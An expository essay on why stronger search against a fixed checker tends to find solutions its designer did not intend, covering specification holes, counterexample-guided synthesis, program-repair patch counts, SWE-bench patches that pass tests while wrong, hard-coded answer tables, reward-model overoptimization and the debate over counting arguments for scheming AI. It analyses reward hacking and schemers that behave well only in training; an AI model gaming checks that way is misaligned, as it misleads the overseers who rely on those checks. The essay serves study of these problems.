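# Why stronger search against a fixed checker more often finds solutions its designer did not intend

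## What a checker accepts, what its designer wants, and what stronger search means

An automatic checker is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed solution without a person judging each case. Examples include a software team's test suite; a program verifier, which tries to prove that code meets a formal specification on every possible input; and a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people will like. With a checker, a machine can solve problems by search, generating candidates, perhaps millions of them, and keeping whatever the checker passes.

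A checker usually captures only part of what its designer wants, so some candidates pass without doing the job. A machine may find such candidates more often the harder it searches, but how far this is true depends on what "harder" and "more often" mean, and each can mean several things. The idea is related to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

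### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes a checker that tests only whether the output is in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show the limit of formal verification. A verifier can give a valid proof that the empty-list program meets the specification on every input, because the specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input.

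*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes a real case much like this one. MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, a tool that repairs buggy code by mutating it and favouring the variants that pass more tests. They gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

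The candidate space is everything the search could produce, which in this example is all programs in some language. The accepted set is the part of that space the checker accepts. An intended solution does what the designer wanted, while an accepted error passes the checker but fails the task. Here is how four candidates do on the input [2, 3, 1, 2]:

| Program | Output | Order-only checker | Status |
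|---|---|---|---|
| Sort correctly | [1, 2, 2, 3] | accepts | intended solution |
| Sort, dropping repeated numbers | [1, 2, 3] | accepts | accepted error |
| Always return an empty list | [] | accepts | accepted error |
| Return the input unchanged | [2, 3, 1, 2] | rejects | rejected error |

Program-repair researchers call an accepted error a "plausible but incorrect patch", and reinforcement learning researchers call it a "hack". The error share is the fraction of a search's accepted candidates that are accepted errors, so it depends on the search as well as the checker. The order-only checker would accept an unlimited number of errors, but a search that proposes only correct sorts has an error share of zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes the same distinction for a language model in training, where the sets of correct answers and hacks stay fixed but how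 often the model samples from each can change.

Tightening a checker can still leave holes that are easy to miss. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, tries successive specifications of sorting for the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1]. The first accepts [5, 5, 5, 5, 5]. Requiring every output number to occur in the input still allows [3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Also requiring every input number to occur in the output still allows [1, 2, 3, 4, 4], which has lost a 2 and gained a 4. The task is fully specified only when the output must be a rearrangement of the input, a requirement Solar-Lezama concedes is not intuitive to write. Experts miss such holes too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, with no repeats,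 so an empty list satisfies it.

A checker can also reject intended solutions. Moya and Thornley's analysis assumes this does not happen, and in one respect it is less worrying than accepting unintended ones. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) points out that when a specification is so strict that no program can meet it, the synthesis tool reports the failure. If the specification instead leaves out something crucial, the tool returns a program without warning, and the designer may discover the omission only later or not at all.

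Stronger checking closes only part of the gap between what a checker accepts and what its designer wants. Tests cover finitely many inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still break the specification on others. A proof over all inputs rules that out, but the specification itself can still differ from the designer's intent. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, and *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) makes the related point that no formal guarantee can cover an intention that exists only in someone's mind.

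### Checkers that give a score

A pass/fail checker accepts or rejects each candidate. A graded checker assigns each candidate a number, and the search looks for candidates with high numbers. GenProg's count of tests passed is a graded checker built from pass/fail ones, while a reward model outputs a graded score directly. Here the proxy score is the number the search optimizes, and the gold score stands for what the designer wants. A graded checker has no sharp accepted set, so the counterpart of an accepted error is a candidate with a high proxy score and a low gold score.

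*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the gold score as a reward that encodes human preferences and is never observed. To get a gold score they could measure, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large, fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained the proxies on its labels. Overoptimization occurs when further increases in the proxy score lower the gold score.

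### Ways to search, and a measure of how far a search has gone

Enumeration tries candidates in a fixed order, commonly shortest first, and stops at the first one the checker accepts. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from a generator, such as a language model, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the generator. Reinforcement learning changes the generator through training that makes answers like the ones the checker rewards more likely.

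KL divergence measures how far such a process has moved from its starting point. Each answer is scored by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, and the divergence is the average score of answers drawn from the optimized distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model originally gave a particular answer one time in a thousand and now always gives it, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

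A convenient formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula tracks the true divergence closely only while n is small relative to the variety of possible answers. If the top-scoring answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn, enough draws will find it nearly every time, and the true divergence levels off near 6.9 nats while the formula keeps rising. Gao and Schulman's paper also warns against using KL divergence to compare different search methods. A model can drift far in directions that affect neither score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

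### Counterexample-guided synthesis and what its success guarantees

Counterexample-guided synthesis, which Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a clear test of whether a search that learns from its failures also eliminates errors the checker accepts, because the method's guarantee is exact. A learner proposes a program that works on every example collected so far. An oracle then either certifies that the program meets the specification on all inputs or returns a counterexample, an input on which it fails. The learner adds the counterexample to the collection and tries again. Each counterexample rules out every program that would fail on that input, which is why the method can work with few examples.

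When the loop runs on the order-only specification, the learner first proposes returning the input unchanged. The oracle answers with [2, 1], which that program leaves in the wrong order. The learner then proposes swapping the first two numbers when they are out of order. That handles [2, 1], but the oracle answers with [1, 3, 2]. The learner now needs a program that works on both examples, and "return an empty list" does. The oracle finds no counterexample, because an empty list is always in order, and the loop reports success.

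If the loop succeeds, the returned program meets the specification for every input. A correct sort would also have ended the loop, and the order in which the learner tries programs determines which of the two it returns. The loop never compares the program with the designer's intent. Extra rounds do not help, because a counterexample can remove only programs that break the specification on some input, and the empty-list program meets it on every input.

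The guarantee depends only on the oracle. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020), which applies the loop to certificates of stability for physical systems, notes that the learner need not be sound because the verifier checks whatever it produces. A weaker oracle gives a weaker guarantee. For example, a bounded checker, which examines a program's behaviour only up to some limit, can certify a program that fails beyond that limit. The loop also may never succeed. Solar-Lezama's example is to find a constant c such that x never equals y + c. No constant works for all x and y, but some constant fits any finite set of examples, so the learner keeps proposing new ones.

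*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) uses "spurious" for candidate programs that fit the examples so far but violate the specification. The oracle catches these programs, so they differ from accepted errors, which get past the oracle as well.

Errors of this kind can be less obvious than an empty list. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a controller that must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything meets this specification, so it is correct by construction, but it is useless. After one request, the environment must either stop making requests or repeat the first one. Either breaks the assumption, so the controller no longer has to grant anything.

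### Three senses of stronger search

Search can become stronger through more attempts or steps, such as a larger n, a longer enumeration, or more rounds of training. It can also cover a larger space of candidates, as when a designer adds operations to the language the programs are written in. Or the searcher can become more capable, as when a larger language model replaces a smaller one while the checker and the number of attempts stay the same.

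More attempts and a better searcher change which members of the accepted set are found, while a larger candidate space changes the set itself. Suppose the only operation a program can use is swapping two elements of the input list. Every program then outputs a rearrangement of its input, so any program that always produces ordered output is a correct sort, and checking order alone is enough. If the designer adds an instruction that returns an empty list, the same checker also accepts a program that doesn't sort. Whether a checker is adequate therefore depends on the candidate space, and a designer who enlarges that space can make a good checker inadequate without changing it.

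Reinforcement learning makes the division a little less clear, because each training step also changes the generator. Training steps still count as attempts, because the designer adds them in the same way, by using more computation on the same starting model.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that stronger search finds more unintended solutions can mean any of these:

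- The count claim: stronger search returns more accepted errors in total.
- The share claim: stronger search raises the error share.
- The outcome claim: stronger search leaves the designer worse off than weaker search would have.

An example shows that the count, share and outcome claims can differ. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2% chance of producing a correct answer and a 1% chance of producing an error that the checker accepts, and the search stops at the first acceptance. With up to 10 attempts, it returns a correct answer 17.5% of the time and an accepted error 8.8% of the time. With up to 100 attempts, the figures are 63.5% and 31.7%. The count claim holds, because accepted errors become more than three times as frequent. The share claim fails, because errors make up one third of accepted answers for any number of attempts. The outcome claim depends on how harmful an error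 is. If a correct answer counts as a gain of 1 and a search that returns nothing counts as 0, longer search improves the expected outcome when an undetected error counts as a loss of less than 2, and worsens it when the loss is greater than 2.

The share of accepted answers that are errors changes only if the chances of an accepted error and of a correct answer grow by different factors. Suppose training raises the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 30% and the chance of an accepted error from 1% to 20%. The error share rises from 33% to 40%, but correct answers become fifteen times as common, and many designers would accept that result. If the chance of a correct answer had risen to 60% instead, the error share would have fallen to 25%, even though accepted errors would still have become twenty times as common. Moya and Thornley's paper therefore treats the error share and the frequency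 of accepted errors separately.

The claim about outcomes needs a baseline, and the literature uses more than one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability by what could happen: a proxy is hackable if there is any pair of policies (ways of behaving) for which moving from one to the other raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says that reward hacking occurs when an optimized policy ends with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Overoptimization, in Gao and Schulman's sense, requires only that the true score fall from its peak. If the true score climbs from 0 to 1 and then slips to 0.6, that is overoptimization but not reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it.

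These claims need different evidence. For independent attempts, the count claim needs no experiment, only a nonzero chance of an accepted error on each try. The share claim has to be measured. Because the checker gives the same verdict to correct answers and accepted errors, somebody has to label a sample of accepted answers with a better judge, such as additional tests or a human reviewer. The outcome claim needs the most evidence. It requires a trustworthy gold score at several search strengths, from the same starting point, and a measured or assumed value for the harm from an undetected error.

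## When accepted wrong solutions outnumber correct ones

A checker often accepts far more wrong solutions than correct ones, which helps explain why stronger search can find more unintended solutions. Making more attempts doesn't change the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, but searching a larger space of candidates can increase it.

### More attempts at fixed odds

Suppose a search draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution and stops at the first one the checker accepts. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of being correct and a 0.3% chance of being an error the checker accepts, the probability that a returned answer is wrong is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 75%, regardless of the number of attempts.

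The number of attempts does affect how often the search returns anything at all. If c is the chance of a correct solution on each attempt and e is the chance of an accepted error, a search of up to n attempts ends with an accepted error with probability

e / (c + e) × [1 − (1 − c − e)^n]

| Attempts allowed | No answer | Correct answer | Accepted error | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 75% |
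| 100 | 67.0% | 8.3% | 24.8% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 24.5% | 73.6% | 75% |

Extra attempts produce answers where there would otherwise be none, and three in four of those answers are wrong. That share stays the same with more attempts, as it did in the earlier example with odds of 2% and 1%. On the same valuation, longer search is worthwhile only if the harm from an undetected error is less than one third of the value of a correct answer. In the earlier example, the limit was twice that value.

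The result is the same if the search goes through a finite list in random order instead of drawing with replacement. Every accepted candidate is equally likely to come first, so the error share equals the fraction of accepted candidates on the list that are errors, whatever the time limit. The share can change only if the list, the order or the checker changes.

### A larger space with the same tests

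A function of four yes/no inputs gives a yes/no answer for each of 16 input combinations, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, such functions. Suppose the designer wants one particular function and tests ten of the combinations. The other six answers can be anything, so 64 functions pass, and 63 of them are wrong. A search that picks among those 64 at random returns a wrong function about 98% of the time.

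Adding a fifth input gives 32 input combinations and about 4.3 billion functions. The same ten tests leave 2^22 of them, about 4.2 million, and only one is the intended function. The tests still reject 1,023 of every 1,024 functions, as they did with four inputs, but there are now many more functions to reject and still only one correct one. Getting back down to 64 survivors would take 26 tests.

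The example depends on the correct solution staying unique while the number of errors grows. If enlarging the language instead gave every program ten equivalent versions, correct programs and errors would both become ten times as numerous, and their shares would not change.

Learning theory has a standard bound on how many tests are enough for a space of a given size. Let H be the number of programs in the space, and let the m tests be inputs drawn at random from the same mix of inputs that the finished program will meet. Consider a program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of those inputs. It passes one test with probability below 1 − ε, and all m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H such programs, so the chance that any of them passes every test is at most H × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

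m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of H, the number of tests required grows much more slowly than the space. If programs are strings of 100 bits, and the designer wants 95% confidence that no accepted program fails on more than 1% of inputs, about 7,230 tests are enough. Doubling the length to 200 bits squares the number of programs but raises the number of tests only to about 14,160. If the search is limited to n candidates fixed before the tests, n can replace H, and going from a thousand attempts to a million adds only about 690 tests.

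This guarantee is strong because it covers every program in the space at once, so it holds even for a search designed to find errors. But real test suites rarely satisfy its conditions, because programmers write tests for cases they have thought of instead of sampling from the inputs the program will receive in use. The bound also limits only how often a program fails, so a program that breaks on one input in a thousand may well pass. The tests must also check the right property, since no number of tests that check only the order of the output will reject the program that returns an empty list.

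### Spurious candidates in program synthesis

Program synthesis shows the effect of a larger search space separately from the effect of a weak checker. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner searches a grammar, which is the set of expressions it may use. Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting, for a given problem and set of examples, as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples but not the specification. If the yes/no functions above are treated as a synthesis problem with ten examples, the potential is 63 with four inputs and about 4.2 million with five.

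Their first five theorems are about how a richer grammar can hurt a learner, either by adding spurious candidates or by increasing the number of examples it needs. Theorem 5 is the simplest. If one grammar contains another, the larger one has at least as much potential for overfitting on any problem and any examples, because every spurious expression in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. The theorem applies to the number of spurious expressions but not their share, since the larger grammar may also contain more correct expressions.

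Theorem 3 gives a condition under which overfitting is unavoidable. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and outputs. If the grammar can express more functions than there are possible sets of m examples, then at least one function cannot be singled out by any set of m examples. When that function is the target, the problem is solvable, but some incorrect function also fits any m examples of the target.

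Theorem 1 is a "no free lunch" result about learners. A deterministic learner makes one proposal for each possible sequence of up to m counterexamples, so if the grammar expresses more functions than there are sequences, the learner never proposes at least one of them. If that function is the answer to a problem, the learner can't find it within m counterexamples, even if the oracle chooses the most helpful ones. A different learner that happens to try the answer first succeeds at once.

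These thresholds are loose. For yes/no functions of four inputs, Theorem 1 shows that every learner has some target it cannot reach with three counterexamples, and Theorem 3 shows that some function stays ambiguous after any four examples. Direct counting gives a much stronger result, since 63 wrong functions fit any ten examples. Theorems 2 and 4 extend the results to infinitely many inputs, but they require a grammar that can express uncountably many functions. They do not apply to ordinary programming languages, which have only countably many programs because each program is a finite string over a finite alphabet.

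Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools (SketchAC, Stoch, EUSolver, CVC4 and LoopInvGen) on 180 problems with a 30-minute limit. The task in each problem was to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop and is strong enough to prove the program correct. They gave each tool six grammars of increasing power, from one that can only test whether numbers are equal to one with arbitrary integer arithmetic. Richer grammars made every tool fail on some problems it could solve with a poorer one. When multiplication by a constant was added to the grammar, CVC4 failed on 21 problems it had solved with a smaller grammar.

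A richer grammar can slow a tool down because there are more expressions to search, or because the tool overfits and proposes more spurious candidates. Counting the counterexamples each run needs helps separate the two causes. In a comparison of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars, the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. Of those slower runs, 67% needed the same number of counterexamples, which points to the size of the space alone, and 27% needed more, which is a sign of overfitting.

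The fib_19 problem, a short loop over four integers, shows the overfitting clearly. LoopInvGen could not solve it with equalities alone. With inequalities added, it took 19 rounds and a third of a second. As the grammar grew further, the number of rounds rose to 57, 57, 76 and 88, and the last run took 68 seconds. The tool found exactly the same invariant with the fourth grammar and the richest one, but with the richest it first tried candidates such as one containing the clause (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which fits a few examples but is unrelated to the loop.

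The oracle rejected all these spurious candidates, so the richer grammar slowed the search and sometimes prevented it from finding an answer, but did not cause a wrong answer. When a finite test suite is the only check, any candidate that passes all the tests goes to the user, so overfitting can lead to wrong solutions being accepted.

Padhi and colleagues also found a way to use rich grammars with fewer of their drawbacks. They ran copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar from the poorest up to the richest allowed, and took the first answer. With this method, failures tended to decrease as the grammars grew richer. A single-threaded version that interleaves the grammars solved 117 competition problems in 429 seconds, while the previous winner had solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

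### A direct count of patches for real bugs

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted both the correct solutions and the accepted errors for two program repair systems, SPR and Prophet. Each system takes a buggy program and a test suite, finds the statements most likely to be at fault, and tries small edits on them, such as tightening a condition, adding a guard or replacing one variable with another. It then runs each edited program on the tests. A patch that passes them all is called "plausible", whether it is correct or an accepted error.

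The benchmark has 69 real bugs from eight open-source programs. Long and Rinard varied the search space by letting the systems edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements and by switching two extensions on or off. One extension added richer conditions, such as comparisons with "less than", and the other added richer replacement values, such as the sum of two variables. This gave 16 spaces for each bug and 1,104 in all. For 45 bugs, no space contained a correct patch. For the other 24, they ran both systems on all 16 spaces, a total of 768 runs, and gave each run 12 hours. Judging correctness was unusually easy because every correct patch in the spaces was small and matched the developers' own patch.

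No search space contained more than four correct patches for any bug, and most contained one or none. Programs other than the php interpreter typically had hundreds of plausible patches per bug, or up to a thousand. With its baseline space of 200 statements and no extensions, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for these programs, of which seven were correct, or about 365 accepted but incorrect patches for each correct one. With richer conditions it found 10,968, of which six were correct, or about 1,830 incorrect patches for each correct one.

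Those pooled ratios overstate how hard it is to find a correct patch for a typical bug. If every bug had 365 plausible but incorrect patches for each correct one, a developer who read ten plausible patches in random order would almost never find a correct one. Long and Rinard calculate that in the baseline space such a developer would find correct patches for about two of the bugs outside php. A few bugs with very weak tests must therefore account for much of the total.

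Results differed for the php bugs, where Prophet's baseline run found 285 plausible patches, 18 of them correct. For three of these bugs, every plausible patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, compared with 773 for the next largest. The comparison is not controlled, since php is also a different program with different bugs. An earlier study they cite provides firmer evidence. Adding at most two tests per bug stopped the repair tool GenProg from producing any patches except its five correct ones, so the added tests mostly left bugs with no patch instead of a wrong one.

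The effect of enlarging the space shows best in Prophet's results on the 24 bugs with a correct patch in at least one space:

| | Baseline space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| First accepted patch is correct | 15 | 6 |
| First accepted patch is an error | 7 | 11 |
| No patch accepted within 12 hours | 2 | 7 |
| Error share of first accepted patches | 32% | 65% |

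Although the largest space contained correct patches for five more bugs, Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer. Errors became more frequent, their share doubled, and the designer was worse off by any sensible valuation, so all three claims hold here. The true error shares are at least as high as those measured, because the 24 bugs leave out the 45 for which any accepted patch would have been an error.

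The losses in the table have two causes. The largest space has about twelve times as many candidate edits as the baseline, so the system may run out of time before it reaches a correct one. It may also accept an incorrect patch first and stop. The results with richer conditions separate these causes fairly well. With these conditions added, the 200-statement space still contains correct patches for 19 bugs, and Prophet still accepted a patch for all 19 in time. But the number of bugs for which it found a correct patch first fell from 15 to 11, and accepted incorrect patches account for all four losses. SPR, which searches in a different order, found 11 correct patches with and without the richer conditions, so having more incorrect patches that pass the checker does not always reduce the number of correct ones found.

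### Language-model patches that pass the tests

Modern coding systems use language models to propose patches instead of going through a list of small edits. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, which gives a system a code repository and a description of a problem, then runs hidden tests taken from the change that originally fixed the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that human reviewers screened for quality.

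Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the accepted patches of three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of accepted patches. Because a difference is not always a mistake, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are errors.

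One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates whenever a user switched off automatic evaluation. The accepted patch skipped the check in that mode. This stopped the false reports, but the library would then also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher figure by strengthening the tests. They added tests for code that the original suite never ran, then had a language model write wrong patches that still passed and wrote tests to reject those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading systems, or 19.8%, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the program had to convert a database password to a string before using it. The original test tried only a password that was already a string, so 25 patches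 without the conversion passed.

Both figures could be too high or too low. Neither set of extra tests is complete, so some errors will have gone undetected. Yu and colleagues also based their tests on the developers' fix. They tried to remove tests that would accept only that fix, but any they missed would cause correct patches to be counted as errors.

The original tests have that fault too. A checker that rejects correct solutions raises the share of errors among the solutions it accepts, even if it accepts no additional errors. In the example at the start of this section, 0.1% of attempts are correct and 0.3% are accepted errors. If the checker wrongly rejects half the correct solutions, the error share rises from 75% to 86%. A search that retries until it passes makes this worse, because after a correct solution is wrongly rejected, the search tries again and may end with an accepted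 error.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026, reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found tests that reject working solutions in at least 59.4% of them. Those tasks are not a random sample, since a task with unfair tests is more likely to look hard. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to judge the whole benchmark and flagged 23% of tasks because their tests demand details that the problem description never mentions. In one task, a date widget crashes when somebody enters an enormous year. The description mentions only the crash, but the test also requires the widget to return the exact text "0-0-0".

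They then loosened the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the leading systems, of which 61% passed. Some of these patches may have passed because the tests became too lenient, since when they applied the same loosening to tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

As a rough estimate, if all the newly passing patches were correct and came from the same systems Yu and colleagues studied, admitting them would add about 1,330 correct patches to the 11,041 and lower the error share from 19.8% to about 17.7%. Wrongly rejected solutions therefore have a modest effect on the share over the whole benchmark, but they can matter much more on a single task. If the tests reject every correct solution that a system proposes, any solution they accept from it is wrong.

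### What a count can predict

The error share of 10% to 20% for language models is far below the 365 errors per correct patch in Long and Rinard's pooled count. The benchmarks differ, so the two figures can't be compared exactly. But the gap is consistent with an objection to the whole line of argument, that we can learn little about which solution a search will return by counting the accepted ones.

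The objection comes from a debate about AI training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well during training only to pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting this is that few goals would make a model value good behaviour for its own sake, while a great many would make good behaviour useful as a temporary strategy. Training rewards the behaviour either way, so on this argument it will probably produce a schemer. In this section's terms, training is the search, high reward is the checker's approval, and schemers are accepted errors.

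Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parallel one whose conclusion is false. Take a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong sums for other pairs. Counting alone would predict that the network learns one of them, but networks trained on this task generalize to new sums. Wider networks, which can express more functions, usually generalize better than narrow ones, the opposite of what counting would predict.

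Ordinary training finds good networks even though bad ones are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks usually lay close to the good ones from ordinary training.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that all outcomes get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any. The answer then depends on what one treats as an outcome. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one chooses two random endpoints, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one chooses a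 random midpoint inside the circle, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the procedure.

The same thing happens with the yes/no functions. Ten tests leave 64 functions of four inputs, 63 of them wrong. Suppose the search draws 16-bit programs instead of functions, and each program is in one of two formats. A program in table format lists the 16 answers. A program in rule format has a 10-bit rule followed by six bits that the computer ignores. If the intended function is the only one of the 64 that a rule can express, there are 64 accepted tables, one of them correct, and 64 accepted copies of the correct rule that differ only in their ignored bits. That makes 65 correct programs and 63 wrong ones, so the error share falls from 98% to 49% with the same tests and the same functions.

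The error share is the probability that the search gives to accepted errors, divided by the probability that it gives to all accepted candidates. Counting gives the same ratio only if the search is equally likely to pick each item counted. For neural networks, a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the network's parameters. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a summary of one researcher's papers, reports that training is more likely to pick functions that take up a large volume of parameter space. Counting each function once therefore gives the wrong ratio. Carlsmith agrees that the space of goals needs a measure, and doesn't rest his case on the strict count. He gives weight to a looser argument, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Belrose and Pope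 reject that too, because the same loose reasoning would have predicted overfitting.

Long and Rinard's data support the objection. SPR follows hand-written rules about which kinds of edit to try first, and Prophet ranks edits with a model trained on correct patches written by human developers. In the baseline space, a correct patch was among the first ten plausible patches for 16 bugs with Prophet and 14 with SPR. The expected number would have been 12.5 if a developer had read Prophet's plausible patches in random order. The gap is proportionally wider outside php, at 5 bugs against about 2. Prophet's order and the random order contain the same accepted patches, so their number alone could not have predicted the difference.

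Prophet's advantage, though, came from human patches, which contain information that the tests do not. Every plausible patch passes every test, so the tests give no reason to prefer the correct one. A language model gets this extra information from the human code it trained on and the problem description it reads. ClearView, a system that Long and Rinard describe, learns which conditions hold in normal runs of a program and searches for patches that restore them. It fixed nine of ten security flaws in Firefox after trying at most three patches for each.

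Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, and notes that if each training step halves the set of remaining models, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the odds. That works only if each step favours the non-schemer. If the checker gives both the same score, more steps of selection on that score alone will not separate them, although the training method may favour one for other reasons.

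A count still measures how much outside information a search needs. If a space holds 365 accepted errors for each correct solution, a search must favour a correct solution 365 times as strongly as a typical error to reach even odds. Without such information, the results are close to what the counts would lead us to expect. An earlier study that Long and Rinard cite found that only four of 44 plausible patches by RSRepair, a repair tool that searches at random, were correct. GenProg, which performed no better than random search on some of the same bugs, produced five correct patches out of 110. Outside information can also mislead a search, for instance when the search prefers short programs and the shortest accepted program is wrong.

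In the comments on the 2026 post, its author reaches a similar position, that counts should give some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how a system is actually trained. A count of patches is fairly close to the actual process, since SPR and Prophet generate and test those patches one at a time, while a count of possible goals for an AI system is much further from anything that training does.

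Outside information also has to remain effective as the search space grows, but Prophet's became less effective. Prophet ranked a correct patch among the first ten for 16 bugs in the baseline space but only 8 in the largest, partly because it ran out of time on some bugs and partly because more accepted wrong patches ranked ahead of the correct one.

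## When wrong solutions are cheaper to find than correct ones

A search that tries candidates in a fixed order and stops at the first accepted one returns the earliest accepted candidate, no matter how many others would be accepted. If an accepted error comes before every correct solution, the search returns an error, even if a thousand correct solutions come later. To predict whether such a search returns a correct solution or an error, it is enough to know how far it must go to reach the first of each.

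### Three measures of cost

When a search tries the shortest programs first, program length is the natural measure of how hard a solution is to find. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. If the shortest correct program is ten bits longer than the shortest wrong program the checker accepts, the search would have to try about a thousand times as many programs to reach the correct one, but it stops once the checker accepts the wrong one.

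For a language model, the natural measure of how hard an answer is to find is the probability p that the starting model gives it. Finding the answer takes 1/p random draws on average. Its difficulty in bits is −log2 p, so a one-in-a-thousand answer has a difficulty of about ten bits. The easier answer is likely, but not certain, to be drawn first. Suppose the checker accepts one correct answer and one error, and the error is three bits easier to find. The error is then eight times as probable, and the search returns it eight times in nine. With seven more correct answers as probable as the first, the search would be equally likely to return a correct answer or the error, so the number of answers of each kind matters as well as their difficulty.

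Solutions also differ in how much computation they need, either to run the program or for a model to reason its way to the answer. A shorter program can need more computation. To find the smallest prime factor of a 30-digit number, trial division takes a few lines of code but may need up to 10^15 divisions. A table of the answers to a hundred such tests is a much longer program, but it finishes at once, so under a time limit only the table passes.

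### A lookup table against a general program

A table of stored test answers is the simplest example of a wrong solution whose length depends on the checker. Suppose storing the answer to one test case takes 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the shortest general program for the task takes 1,000. A table for n tests then takes 20n tokens, so it is shorter than the general program if there are fewer than 50 tests and longer if there are more.

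The crossover, in number of tests, is the length of the general program divided by the number of tokens needed to store one case. At 20 tokens per case, a harder task that needs a 5,000-token program has its crossover at 250 tests. If the original task has long answers, so that each case takes 100 tokens, its crossover is only 10 tests. A task is impossible, and has no crossover, if one test contradicts the task description. Every correct program then fails, while the table still passes at 20 tokens per test, however many tests the designer adds. Researchers sometimes build impossible tasks on purpose, because any solution that passes must be wrong.

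A program can also combine a general method with a table of stored answers. Suppose the general method takes 300 tokens and passes 90% of n tests, and the table stores the remaining answers at 20 tokens each. The whole program is then about 300 + 2n tokens long.

| Tests | Full table | Partial program with a table | General program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 800 | 380 | 1,000 |
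| 100 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 350 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 |

The full table stops being the shortest program at about 17 tests, but the general program does not become the shortest until there are more than 350. A designer who considered only the full table when calculating how many tests were needed would write 50 and still get a wrong program, though it would handle most inputs.

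Adding more tests of the same kind does not rule out a wrong program whose length stays the same as tests are added, such as one that always returns an empty list, which is shorter than any correct sorting program.

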